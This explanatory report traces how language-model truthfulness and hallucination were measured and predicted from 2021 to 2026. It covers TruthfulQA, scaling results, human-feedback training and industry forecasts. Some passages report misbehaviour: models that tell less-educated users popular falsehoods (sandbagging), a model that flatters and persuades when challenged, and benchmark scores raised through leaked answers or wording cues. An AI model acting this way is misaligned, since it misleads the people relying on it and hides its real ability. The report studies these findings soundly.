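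In response, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 announcement from the benchmark's creators, introduced a version with one true and one false option per question. It reports that nearly all models did better with two options than with the full set, and concludes that past models had probably not exploited the weakness much. The higher scores are not strong evidence for that conclusion, because a guess is right half the time with two options and much less often with five or six.

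The announcement also reports that the original finding, inverse scaling, no longer holds even for models that have had only pretraining, although the creators were unsure whether this was also true when models write their own answers. Models with post-training still did substantially better than pretrained ones of similar general ability. The creators thought the strongest model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level on the new version.

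The two-option version also has shortcuts. Namjoo and colleagues report that a small language model described in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), trained to pick the right option without seeing the question, reached 83% accuracy. They gave a simple statistical classifier just six features of each answer, such as its length and the number of negations, and it told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time. The main clue is an opening negation, which appears in 25% of the true answers and 6% of the false ones, according to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*. This is partly unavoidable, because the right response to a myth is often "no". But when the researchers had a language model write 131 new pairs with these clues reversed, the classifier got every one wrong.

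Namjoo and colleagues have released a subset of 476 question pairs on which the six features do little better than chance. The subset removes this shortcut but not the leaked answers. A high score from a 2026 model could reflect truthfulness, general knowledge, memorised answers or the use of cues in how true answers are worded, and there is no way to distinguish these from the score alone. A low score is easier to interpret, because all four would have raised it. TruthfulQA is therefore more useful for exposing failures in current models than for showing that they are truthful.

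## 2022 to early 2023: new models and human feedback raise the scores

The next large models departed from the pattern Lin and colleagues had found. In December 2021, three months after TruthfulQA came out, DeepMind, an AI lab owned by Google's parent company, reported that its models scored higher on the test as they grew. In March 2023 OpenAI reported a large improvement for GPT-4. The newer models differed from GPT-3 in size, in training text and, in some cases, in post-training on human ratings. Few published comparisons changed only one of these.

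### Gopher: more parameters, the same amount of text

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) introduced Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and five smaller models. DeepMind trained all six on 300 billion tokens from the same collection of web pages, books, news and code, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of the effect of size.

The researchers used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA in which each question has one true option, and the option to which the model assigns the highest probability counts as its answer. Guessing would score 22.6%. They tried the prompt from the original study and one of their own, which began "A highly knowledgeable and intelligent AI answers multiple-choice questions". They also tried listing the options in their own prompt, and then adding ten sample questions with answers. The table gives the percentage of correct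 answers.

| | Original prompt | DeepMind's prompt | DeepMind's prompt, options listed | Options listed, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 22.5 | 20.4 | 21.7 | 22.0 |
| 7.1 billion | 25.3 | 21.5 | 23.0 | 22.9 |
| 280 billion | 27.3 | 25.3 | 29.5 | 43.7 |

Scores rose with size in every column, but not by much in the first three. With the original prompt, a 200-fold increase in size raised the score by 4.8 points, to less than five points above chance. A score near 25% on 817 questions has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the differences between the two smaller models mean little. Over the same increase, accuracy on TriviaQA tripled, from 18.8% to 57.2%. Gopher had learned far more facts than the small model but was only slightly better at rejecting misconceptions.

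In the last column, by contrast, ten samples added 14 points to Gopher's score and made almost no difference to the smaller models. The samples were other TruthfulQA questions, so they showed the model that the literal truth scores higher than the popular answer. They may also have revealed cues in how the true options are worded. Either way, Gopher scored 43.7% with information about the test that a user's question doesn't normally provide. But size still mattered, because only the largest model could make use of the samples. Lin and colleagues had predicted something similar, that telling a model to be truthful would have more effect on larger models.

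Even with the samples, Gopher made some odd mistakes. One question says that people speak French in France, English in England and Welsh in Wales, and asks what they speak in Austria. Gopher chose "In Austria, they speak Austrian."

Rae and colleagues ruled out the possibility that answers had leaked into the training text, because DeepMind had assembled it about a year before TruthfulQA appeared. They suggested three reasons why their trend differed from GPT-3's: their training text was more representative, the TruthfulQA researchers had used GPT-3 to filter their questions, and DeepMind had shown its models the answer options. Showing the options can't be the whole explanation, because scores also rose with model size when the options were hidden. The effect of the training text is harder to judge because all six models shared it.

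### Chinchilla: fewer parameters, more text

A few months later DeepMind published a model that was smaller than Gopher and much better at TruthfulQA. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, had asked how a developer with a fixed amount of computation should divide it between a bigger model and more training text. The computation needed for pretraining is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so a developer who doubles one has to halve the other. They trained over 400 models and fitted the results to this formula:

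L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the penalty for too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little text. A, B, α and β are constants the researchers estimated from the results. They concluded that parameters and text should grow in roughly equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times the computation make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Under the new rule, Gopher was about four times too large for the computation DeepMind had used to train it.

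Chinchilla was trained to test this rule, using about the same amount of computation as Gopher and the same collection of text, with slightly different proportions from each source. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| TruthfulQA, no samples | 29.5 | 43.6 |
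| TruthfulQA, ten samples | 43.7 | 66.7 |
| TriviaQA, 64 samples | 57.2 | 64.6 |
| Natural Questions, 64 samples | 28.2 | 35.5 |

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that the result was in stark contrast with the original TruthfulQA findings, and that "better modelling of the pre-training data alone can lead to substantial improvements" on the test. This is the clearest claim of the period that pretraining could fix imitative falsehoods without human feedback.

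Chinchilla's results support scaling up the training data rather than model size alone, since Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters. They also show an improvement rather than a cure, since Chinchilla still chose a false option on a third of the questions after seeing ten examples, and on more than half without them.

Hoffmann and colleagues did not explain how predicting text better could make a model more truthful when the text itself contains the misconceptions. One possible explanation is that a better predictor is more sensitive to context. A prompt that describes a highly knowledgeable AI and then lists lettered options looks like an exam with an answer key, where the answers are usually correct. A weaker predictor would be more likely to repeat whatever people most often write about the subject. If this is right, part of the improvement depends on the prompt, and a user who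 asks about a myth the way believers talk about it would benefit less. Adding samples to the prompt raised Chinchilla's score by 23 points and Gopher's by 14, which fits this explanation.

The comparison is also limited to two large DeepMind training runs, with none in between. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen test material, although the TruthfulQA answers did not yet exist when DeepMind collected the text.

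TruthfulQA's creators were more cautious about what the new models had achieved. They compared several of them in February 2022 and updated the comparison in May. With the original prompt and the options hidden, Gopher scored 27.3%, barely ahead of the 26% scored by the smallest GPT-Neo (125 million parameters). When Gopher wrote its own answers, about 22% were both truthful and informative, within the range GPT-3 had reached with different prompts. They could not rank Chinchilla because it seemed to have been tested differently. Chinchilla's published comparison gives Gopher 29.5%, which matches DeepMind's format with the options listed. Chinchilla's scores therefore show a large gain over Gopher, but they are not comparable with GPT-3's 2021 scores.

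Lin and colleagues concluded that the effect of scale was still uncertain. Each new upward trend rested on three model sizes. To illustrate, they extended one trend in a straight line and found that a model with 10^20 parameters, hundreds of millions of times as many as GPT-3, would score only 48%, though they expected faster progress than that. In a later version of their paper, they acknowledged "a return to a positive scaling trend for the largest model sizes", but still thought that retrieval, prompts and fine-tuning were more efficient than scaling for making models truthful.

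### When falling scores turn round

In a family of models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, TruthfulQA scores had fallen with size among the smaller models and risen with size among the larger ones. Researchers call this pattern U-shaped scaling, and in 2022 they found several other examples of it.

Most of these came from a contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, which offered money for tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report that it drew 99 submissions and that 11 won prizes. All 11 were third prizes. The judges gave no first or second prize, partly because many of the tasks did not show that the failure would matter much in the real world. From the winning tasks and earlier research, the organisers proposed four causes:

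- **Strong prior.** The model relies on text it has memorised instead of following the prompt. Told to write a famous quotation with a different last word, larger models are more likely to write the usual one.
- **Unwanted imitation.** The model reproduces an undesirable pattern in its training text. McKenzie and colleagues put TruthfulQA in this group.
- **Distractor task.** The model does an easier task that resembles the real one. Asked to round 93786.33378597 to two significant digits, some larger models consistently choose 93786.33, which is rounded to two decimal places.
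- **Misleading samples.** The samples in the prompt are correct but suggest the wrong rule. In one task every good bet in the samples wins and every bad bet loses, so larger models learn to judge a bet by its result and then approve of a terrible bet that happened to pay off.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. On six tasks, performance was U-shaped, falling and then rising as the models grew, and on a seventh it improved steadily. Performance still got worse with size on the other four, but when the researchers added one sample question with its answer to the prompt, those curves also became U-shaped or flat.

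Wei and colleagues suggest that the U-shaped curve comes from a distractor task, an easier task that a model can do instead of the real one. A small model can do neither, so it scores near chance. A medium-sized model does the easier task, which lowers its score. A large model recognises the real task and does that instead. Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and did not test it. They also point out that a U-shaped curve doesn't mean a model has solved the task, because the largest PaLM often did no better than the smallest.

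This explanation is of little help with imitative falsehoods. McKenzie and colleagues thought it fitted distractor tasks and misleading samples, but they found the other two causes harder to predict. A larger model might learn when to set aside what people usually write, or it might reproduce that writing more faithfully. They also found that on a task testing whether a model obeys instructions hidden in its input, performance first improved with size and then got worse. So the falling scores in 2021 and the rising scores in 2022 were both weak evidence that those trends would continue.

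Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, found that scores could also fall during training. They tested the eight Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, using copies saved at eight points in pretraining, from 4 billion tokens to the full 300 billion. On both multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, accuracy fell as the number of parameters and training tokens increased. Accuracy also fell faster during training in larger models.

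This seems to contradict the Chinchilla result, where more text went with a much higher score. The two results could be different parts of one U-shaped curve, because Chinchilla had about six times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model and nearly five times as much text. But the two smaller Gopher models in the table above overlap with Pythia in size and were trained on the same number of tokens, and their scores did not fall as size increased. The obvious remaining difference is what the text contained. Pythia's came from a public collection called the Pile, while Lin and colleagues note that DeepMind filtered Gopher's more heavily for high-quality and scientific sources. Better sources may contain fewer misconceptions or correct more of them. But the tests also differed in their details, and none of these researchers varied the quality of the text while holding its quantity fixed.

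### How a model learns from human ratings

All the gains so far came from pretraining and prompts. To make InstructGPT, OpenAI instead post-trained GPT-3 on human ratings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process in three steps.

First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses to users' requests. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these, using about 13,000 prompts.

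Second, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a score, r. For each pair of responses, training minimises this quantity:

−log σ(r_preferred − r_other)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns the difference between the scores into the probability that a rater would prefer the first response. If the preferred response scores two points higher than the other, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training changes the reward model's parameters to correct the order.

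Third, OpenAI trained the model with reinforcement learning on about 31,000 further prompts, using the reward model to score its responses. This training alone can produce strange responses that the reward model overrates, so OpenAI subtracted from the score a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those it had after the first step. For the final InstructGPT models, OpenAI also mixed in some ordinary pretraining, because reinforcement learning without it had made the model worse at several standard language tests.

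These formulas have no term for truth. Truth affects the reward only if the raters notice a falsehood and mark it down. They could often check a summary against the document, but they would have had more trouble checking an obscure date. Ouyang and colleagues also told the raters to put helpfulness first when producing training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

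### What human feedback changed

The clearest improvement was in tasks where the response should use only the text the user supplied, such as summarising. GPT-3 added information missing from the text in 41% of cases, and InstructGPT did so in 21%. These figures measure faithfulness to the supplied text rather than truth. They also combine models of different sizes, so they can't show whether size made a difference.

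The TruthfulQA result is less clear. The InstructGPT paper's introduction says that the model gives truthful and informative answers "about twice as often as GPT-3", but its results section calls the improvements "small but significant". The first claim probably came from automatic grading. TruthfulQA's creators found that the automatic grader overrated InstructGPT, which writes long, heavily qualified answers. For example, when asked which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, it replied that this is difficult to say because it depends on population, resources and investment in research, although the question can be answered by counting the prizes. When OpenAI had people grade the answers, the best version of InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers to about 29% of the questions, compared with between 18% and 24% for GPT-3 with ordinary prompts.

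Human feedback made the model more likely to abstain. When instructed to say "I have no comment" unless it was certain, InstructGPT tended to abstain on questions that GPT-3 would answer confidently but falsely.

Human feedback could teach a model to write responses that people liked without making it more truthful. Raters preferred the responses of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but on TruthfulQA it did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of its own size.

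Later results were mixed too. McKenzie and colleagues cite research at Anthropic in which human feedback reversed the tendency of larger models to repeat common misconceptions. Anthropic's model with 52 billion parameters scored about 31% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, ahead of Gopher, a model five times its size. Anthropic had told its raters to reward honest answers. But *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports that post-training on human preferences lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by an average of 25% across several models and two training methods. (This is probably a relative figure, because the paper elsewhere says that truthfulness "slightly decreases".) Most of the decline came from the first step, in which the model imitates sample responses. Post-training on human ratings evidently does not make a model more truthful by default, and much may depend on what the sample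 responses contain and what the raters reward.

### Do larger models know what they don't know?

More feedback can't supply an answer that a model lacks, but the model could still avoid a falsehood by abstaining. To do that, it has to identify which answers it lacks, and the early evidence was discouraging. Rae and colleagues had the Gopher family of models classify factual claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, without any documents to consult. Larger models were better at telling supported claims from refuted ones, and Gopher reached 78%. But beyond about one billion parameters, the models got no better at telling refuted claims from those with too little information. Rae and colleagues concluded that the models "do not reliably recognize that they lack information to provide an answer".

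Seven months later Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published a more hopeful result in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). In one experiment a model answered a question and then estimated the probability that its answer was true. In another, the researchers trained models to estimate, before answering, whether they would get a question right. Larger models were better at both. The trained models' estimates were less reliable on kinds of question that this training had not covered.

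This encouraged optimism because it addressed the weakest step in the argument for scale, the inference that a model with fewer gaps in its knowledge would make fewer things up. Suppose a model would answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly. If it can predict its errors well enough to decline 30 of those 40, while also declining 6 it would have got right, it gives 54 right answers and 10 wrong ones. The share of its answers that are wrong falls from 40% to about 16%, although the model has learned nothing new about the world. If larger models predict their errors better, scale both reduces the number of gaps and makes them easier to detect.

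However, the result concerned an ability that pretraining does not train a model to use. A developer would still have to train the model to decline to answer when its estimate is low.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best comparison of pretraining and feedback from this period. After pretraining alone, GPT-4 was "only slightly better" than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. It was far ahead only after post-training with human feedback. But OpenAI did not check whether the post-training data contained TruthfulQA questions, so part of the gain could come from memorised answers.

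The report also gives results for nine sets of factual questions that OpenAI had designed to be difficult. GPT-4's accuracy was 19 percentage points higher than that of the latest GPT-3.5 model in ChatGPT. The two models differed in both pretraining and post-training, and outsiders could not separate their effects. McKenzie and colleagues did not have a figure for the computation that GPT-4 had used. The report gives only accuracy, so the 19-point difference does not show that hallucinations fell by 19 points.

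Human feedback alone probably does not explain GPT-4's gain on TruthfulQA, since OpenAI had also used feedback on GPT-3 with only modest improvement. One explanation is that GPT-4 had learned more of the true answers in pretraining, and feedback then taught it to give them instead of the popular ones. If so, the benefit of feedback depends on the model, and comparing one model before and after feedback understates what pretraining contributed. This remains a guess, because OpenAI had probably improved its feedback methods between the two models too, but it fits Lin and colleagues' 2021 prediction that scaling would work best in combination with fine-tuning.

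Post-training also worsened the calibration of GPT-4, which had been highly calibrated after pretraining. Kadavath and colleagues had given people reason to hope that a large model could use its own confidence to decide when to abstain, but the training that made GPT-4 more truthful on TruthfulQA made that confidence less reliable. The report warns that GPT-4 "can also be confidently wrong in its predictions" and fail to double-check its work when it is likely to make a mistake.

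## 2023: predictions with dates, and the case against them

In 2023, several researchers and company leaders predicted that hallucination would soon be largely solved, and some gave a date. None of them said that making models larger would be enough. Few gave both a firm deadline and a detailed explanation of how the problem would be solved.

### The argument that models already know enough

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, gave the clearest case for further training. In early 2023 Craig Smith, host of the podcast *Eye on AI*, told him that OpenAI's model had credited him with awards he had never won. Sutskever replied that pretraining teaches a model about the world very well but is less effective at making it produce good output, which is the purpose of human feedback. According to an automatic transcript of the interview, Coconote's *Ilya Sutskever's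 Insights on AI Evolution*, he hoped that with better feedback "we could just teach it to not hallucinate". He said "let's find out" whether the model would learn this, but thought there was quite a high chance that feedback would address hallucinations "completely". He set no deadline, though he doubted that the limitations models had then would remain in two years.

Sutskever based his optimism on the claim that pretrained models "already know everything they need to know about the underlying reality". If so, a developer only has to get the model to output what it has learned. Smith's awards are a hard case for this view, because a model trained on very little text about Smith has no list of awards to draw on. Feedback would have to teach it to abstain, but a stranger rating the answer might not know that Smith never won a Pulitzer Prize. When Smith asked whether his own corrections would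 train the model, Sutskever said that OpenAI hired people to teach it and that they used AI tools to help.

Sutskever was less confident in another 2023 interview, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that if the technology disappointed, the most likely reason would be poor reliability, because people would "still have to look over the answers and double-check everything".

Samuel Bowman's *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (April 2023) came closest to predicting that scale would help. Bowman, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, wrote that models already tracked internally which statements were true, that larger models did this better, and that developers might "soon" be able to reduce hallucination by making better use of this ability. He based this partly on Kadavath and colleagues' findings from 2022.

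In Bowman's account, scale provides the ability, but developers still need a way to make the model use it. That might be difficult because, he writes, "there are no reliable techniques for steering the behavior of LLMs". He also describes sandbagging, in which models are more likely to endorse a common misconception when the user seems less educated. Such a model can evidently give the right answer to one person and the wrong one to another.

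Bowman also gave a reason to distrust any predicted date. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but they generally can't predict when a model will acquire a particular skill, so a lab that pays for a larger model is "buying a mystery box". Still, forecasters had recently underestimated progress. In a summer 2021 competition, they predicted how well language models would do on two tasks over the next four years. Within a year, the models had substantially exceeded the forecast for 2024.

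A year later Raza Habib, co-founder of the London start-up Humanloop, made a similar argument and gave a date. He said at a conference in April 2024 that models are surprisingly well calibrated until developers train them on human preferences, which undoes the calibration. OpenAI had reported the same loss in GPT-4. Habib thought developers needed to find out how to preserve calibration. Royle (2024) reported in *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* that when pressed for a timeline, Habib said "Within a year". Habib added that models could be useful without a solution, since people were used to checking search results.

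### The dated predictions

Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the AI company Inflection, made the best-known prediction in June 2023, when he wrote on X that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz quotes the post and some of the replies in *AI gets accurate*. Suleyman gave no reason in the quoted text, and Sridhar Ramaswamy, a former Google executive, asked him to elaborate and perhaps point to relevant papers. Ramaswamy doubted that a model's output could be better than its input, which included the internet's many false claims.

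"By 2025" most naturally means before 2025 begins, which gave the industry about 18 months. A generous reader could extend the deadline to the end of 2025, which gave it about 30.

"Largely eliminated" is just as unclear. According to Gary Marcus, who had offered Suleyman a bet, Suleyman defined it as a model that "still goofs 20% of the time". Marcus's account doesn't specify which questions the model would be asked or what the 20% is a percentage of. GPT-3 already answered only 29% of TriviaQA questions wrong in 2020, so 20% was a modest target for quiz questions. It was much more ambitious for questions about misconceptions or obscure people. If the 20% referred to all questions, a model could meet the target by declining 80 questions out of 100 and getting the other 20 wrong.

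Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave his estimate in New Delhi the same month. Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who uses AI to invent recipes, had told him that a hallucination in a recipe was a serious problem. Altman replied, "I think it will take us a year and a half, two years", as O'Brien reported in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will...* (2023) for the Associated Press. His estimate meant a date between December 2024 and June 2025.

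Altman thought OpenAI would get the problem to "a much, much better place", and also that "we won't still talk about these". A large improvement would fulfil the first prediction but not the second. He said only that the model would need to learn when a user wants creativity and when they want accuracy, which sounds more like a matter of training than of size. He also told the audience that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anybody else on Earth.

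Fortune (2023) reported in March 2023 that Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, expected weaknesses such as poor abstract reasoning to be "largely fixed in less than two years". He thought progress would be fast because so much of the software industry was turning to AI. In July he wrote that "over time, AI models can be taught to distinguish fact from fiction", and cited a 2022 OpenAI paper as promising work. He gave no deadline for this, so the two-year prediction from March doesn't apply to it.

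Gordon Crovitz is co-chief executive of NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. At the end of 2023 he predicted that in 2024 models would "begin to stop confabulating, hallucinating". Even a small improvement could fulfil that prediction, but he also hoped that companies would spend the year "eliminating or at least significantly reducing" false claims. He expected commercial pressure to drive the improvement, because the businesses and governments that pay for AI models insist on trustworthy information.

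Crovitz also recommended a remedy that his own company, NewsGuard, sold. Microsoft had licensed NewsGuard's ratings and catalogue of false claims for its chatbot, which often cited good sources on news topics as a result. His evidence that the problem was serious came from a NewsGuard test in which ChatGPT and Google's Bard spread known falsehoods from the news between 80% and 98% of the time. A catalogue of known falsehoods should help with that kind of error, but it would not supply facts a model lacks, such as a person's birthday.

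The shortest deadline is also the least well documented. In 2025 Marcus told the news agency AFP that Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, "bet me any amount of money that hallucinations would go away in three months". Marcus was recalling a conversation from 2023, and this report has no other evidence of what Hoffman said. Hoffman may have used different words or attached conditions.

The table sets out what each speaker committed himself to.

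| Speaker and date | Deadline | Result | Expected cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever, early 2023 | None | Hallucinations addressed "completely" | Better human feedback |
| Gates, March 2023 | Less than two years | Weaknesses such as abstract reasoning "largely fixed" | More of the industry working on AI |
| Bowman, April 2023 | "Soon" | Less hallucination | Better use of an ability that improves with scale |
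| Suleyman, June 2023 | "By 2025" | "Largely eliminated", or 20% errors according to Marcus | None given |
| Altman, June 2023 | December 2024 to June 2025 | "A much, much better place"; people no longer talk about it | Learning when accuracy matters |
| Gates, July 2023 | "Over time" | Models can distinguish fact from fiction | Teaching the models |
| Hoffman, 2023, as recalled by Marcus | Three months | Hallucinations "go away" | None given |
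| Crovitz, late 2023 | 2024 | Models "begin to stop" | Commercial pressure and licensed data |
| Habib, April 2024 | April 2025 | Problem solved | Preserving calibration |

### The bets

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for his warnings about the technology, replied "Bet?" to Suleyman's post. Marcus responded that he had already offered Suleyman a $25,000 bet and received no answer, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to double the stake. In a later post, Marcus reported the 20% definition. He objected that it was unacceptable for providers of news, biography and medical information to make things up a fifth of the time, and said companies should be legally responsible for their errors if they could do no better.

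At the end of the year, Crovitz described the exchange as still only "a proposed bet". Marcus told AFP that he had offered to bet Hoffman $100,000 and that Hoffman had declined.

An executive who believes his prediction might still refuse a public bet on it for legal or reputational reasons, or because the money doesn't matter to him. The greater loss was that, without a bet, the two sides never had to agree in writing on a set of questions, whether to count abstentions, and the exact date of the deadline.

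### Bender and Marcus

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, was one of the critics who had asked in 2021 how big was too big for a language model. She disagreed with the optimists, telling the Associated Press in 2023 that hallucination "isn't fixable" because it is "inherent in the mismatch between the technology and the proposed use cases". She argued that a language model only represents how likely different strings of words are and makes up all its text in the same way, so when the text is correct, "that is by chance".

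This fits the pretraining objective, but "by chance" is too strong a description of the results. GPT-3 got most TriviaQA questions right, and a model that chose answers without regard to the facts would have got almost none. A system trained only to predict text can evidently learn a good deal about what is true, even if nothing in its training guarantees that it will use what it has learned.

Bender also made a more specific prediction, which does not depend on that point. O'Brien reported that Bender accepted that developers might tune models to be right more often, but expected the remaining failures to occur in more obscure cases, where readers would be less likely to notice them. If she was right, each remaining error would become more dangerous as the error rate fell, because readers would check less and mistakes would be harder to spot.

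Some of the disagreement came from the word "fixable". Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told the same reporter that models are designed to predict the next word, "and so there will be some rate at which the model does that inaccurately". Neither she nor Bender, a critic of the technology, expected an error rate of zero. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) considers what a 2024 proof that hallucinations are inevitable means in practice. A model that is wrong once in a billion answers will eventually produce a falsehood if enough people use it, but hardly any of them will see one. Proof that errors are inevitable therefore doesn't refute Altman's or Suleyman's predictions that they would become rare or unimportant. It also doesn't follow, from a proof that errors could in principle become negligible, that a company will achieve this by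 a given year.

Marcus objected to scaling and to language models as an approach. At the start of 2025, he reviewed his forecasts and wrote that he had been predicting since 2022 that the benefits of pure scaling would run out. He listed factuality among the weaknesses that current techniques had not overcome, but he also wrote that AI "will presumably solve all of these someday". He favoured neurosymbolic AI, which tries to build in something like human logic instead of relying only on training on vast amounts of data.

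Marcus himself predicted with high confidence that in 2025 hallucinations "will continue to haunt generative AI", which is about as vague as "largely eliminated". Both men could have claimed to be right about a model that gave false answers to 10% of questions, because it would beat the 20% that Marcus attributed to Suleyman and most people would agree that hallucinations still haunted it.

### LeCun's argument that errors compound

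Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, offered a mathematical reason for pessimism in 2023. He supposed that each token a model writes has some probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, and that the text never gets back. If the errors are independent, the probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct at the end is:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each step has a 1% chance of error, the probability that 100 steps all succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The table shows how this probability changes with the error rate and the length of the answer.

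| Chance of error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

LeCun concluded that models of this type could not be fixed without a major redesign. The arithmetic is correct, and it explains why a model that does well on short answers can still be unreliable over a long report. But cutting the error rate e by a factor of ten allows answers ten times as long with the same chance of success. The formula sets no lower limit on e, so it can't show that larger or better-trained models will fail at any particular length.

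It also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of 100 steps each and makes 100 errors in total, an average of 1% per step. If the errors are scattered independently, about 37 of the answers will have none. If the model makes ten errors in each of ten answers, the other 90 will have none. Real errors probably cluster to some extent, because some subjects are harder than others. A model may write an accurate biography of a president and get nearly everything wrong about a little-known chemist.

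One error can also cause others. If a biography begins by giving the chemist the wrong profession, the model may invent a career to fit. The average error rate therefore overstates how likely the model is to make a first error. The share of flawless answers depends on the chance of an error at each step when every earlier step was right.

The other assumption is that a model can't recover. Suppose that at each step a text that has gone wrong has a probability r of returning to a correct line. The share of long answers that are on a correct line at the end then settles at:

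r / (r + e)

With e at 1% and r at 10%, this share is about 91%, and it stays there however long the answer gets. Even a modest ability to recover therefore prevents the exponential decline towards zero in LeCun's version, where r is zero.

How much this helps depends on the task. In a calculation, only the final result may matter, so a mistake the model later corrects does no harm. In a biography, a false date misleads anyone who stops reading before the correction, unless the model checks a draft before showing it. The model also has to detect the mistake. An arithmetic slip often leads to a contradiction later, but an invented birthday usually doesn't.

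Users can't reliably correct a model's mistakes either. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which professionals at Boston Consulting Group challenged mistakes in a model's output. The more they pushed back, the more the model used persuasion techniques such as flattery.

Compounding errors can't explain the simplest hallucinations. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, and each answer was only a few tokens long. The model was wrong because it had not learned the date and answered anyway. LeCun's argument applies to long texts, but many of the closed-book tests that researchers use to measure hallucination require only a single name, date or number.

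Smith asked Sutskever about LeCun's idea that language models lack an underlying, non-linguistic model of the world. Sutskever disagreed, saying that text teaches a model more than one might expect, though more slowly than images do. For example, he said, a model trained only on text represents purple as more similar to blue than to red. His answer doesn't address the compounding of errors.

### What happened as the deadlines passed

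At the beginning of 2025, when Suleyman's deadline expired on the stricter reading, Marcus wrote that there was "still no robust solution to hallucinations". Altman's two years ended in June. That month Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) reported that hallucinations kept embarrassing users, and that some researchers thought developers would never fully fix them. It also said that AI makers could do more about the problem but were prioritising speed and scale. In September 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech and Altman's company, OpenAI, wrote that hallucinations "persist even in state-of-the-art systems".

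Altman's claim that the problem would be in a much better place has to be checked against measured error rates. People were evidently still talking about hallucination, but this is weak evidence of how often it happened, because complaints could increase while the model improved. If ten times as many people use a model and its error rate falls by a factor of five, the total number of errors doubles.

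Sutskever's later comments were about scale in general rather than hallucination. By November 2025 he had left OpenAI and founded his own company. In a second interview with Patel, he said making models another hundred times larger would make a difference but would not transform what they could do.

On 12 June 2023, Metaculus opened a forecasting question, *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023). The question was whether, by 30 June 2025, OpenAI would achieve a fivefold reduction from GPT-4's level at release. That deadline was close to the end of Altman's range. The community estimate was 80% when 47 people had made forecasts, according to an earlier copy of the page, but had fallen to 10% by the end, when 65 had. The question resolved as "No".

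The forecasters seem to have been too optimistic for most of that time. Under the site's scoring rule, a constant forecast of 50% gets a baseline score of zero. The community scored −85.7, about what a constant forecast of 72% would have scored. So the optimism was not limited to people with AI products to sell, although 65 forecasters is a small group.

OpenAI may have made progress despite this result. For example, if GPT-4 had answered 40% of questions wrongly, a fivefold reduction would have required an error rate of 8%, so a model that reached 10% would have fallen short.

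## 2022 to 2026: which errors shrink as models grow

In 2023, people making predictions about hallucination mostly treated it as a single problem. Between 2022 and 2026, researchers measured different kinds of error separately and found that larger size reduces some much more than others. Larger models make far fewer mistakes about well-known subjects. They improve more slowly on obscure facts, and most of them will still describe nonexistent software if its name sounds plausible.

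### Rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, searched training text to estimate how often each fact appeared in it. For a question such as where the poet Dante was born, they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. Their software took about three weeks to identify the people, places and things in 2.1 terabytes of text. The counts are rough. When the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

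The number of relevant documents in the training text still predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, an openly available model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had about 10 relevant documents in its training text, and over 55% of those that had about 10,000.

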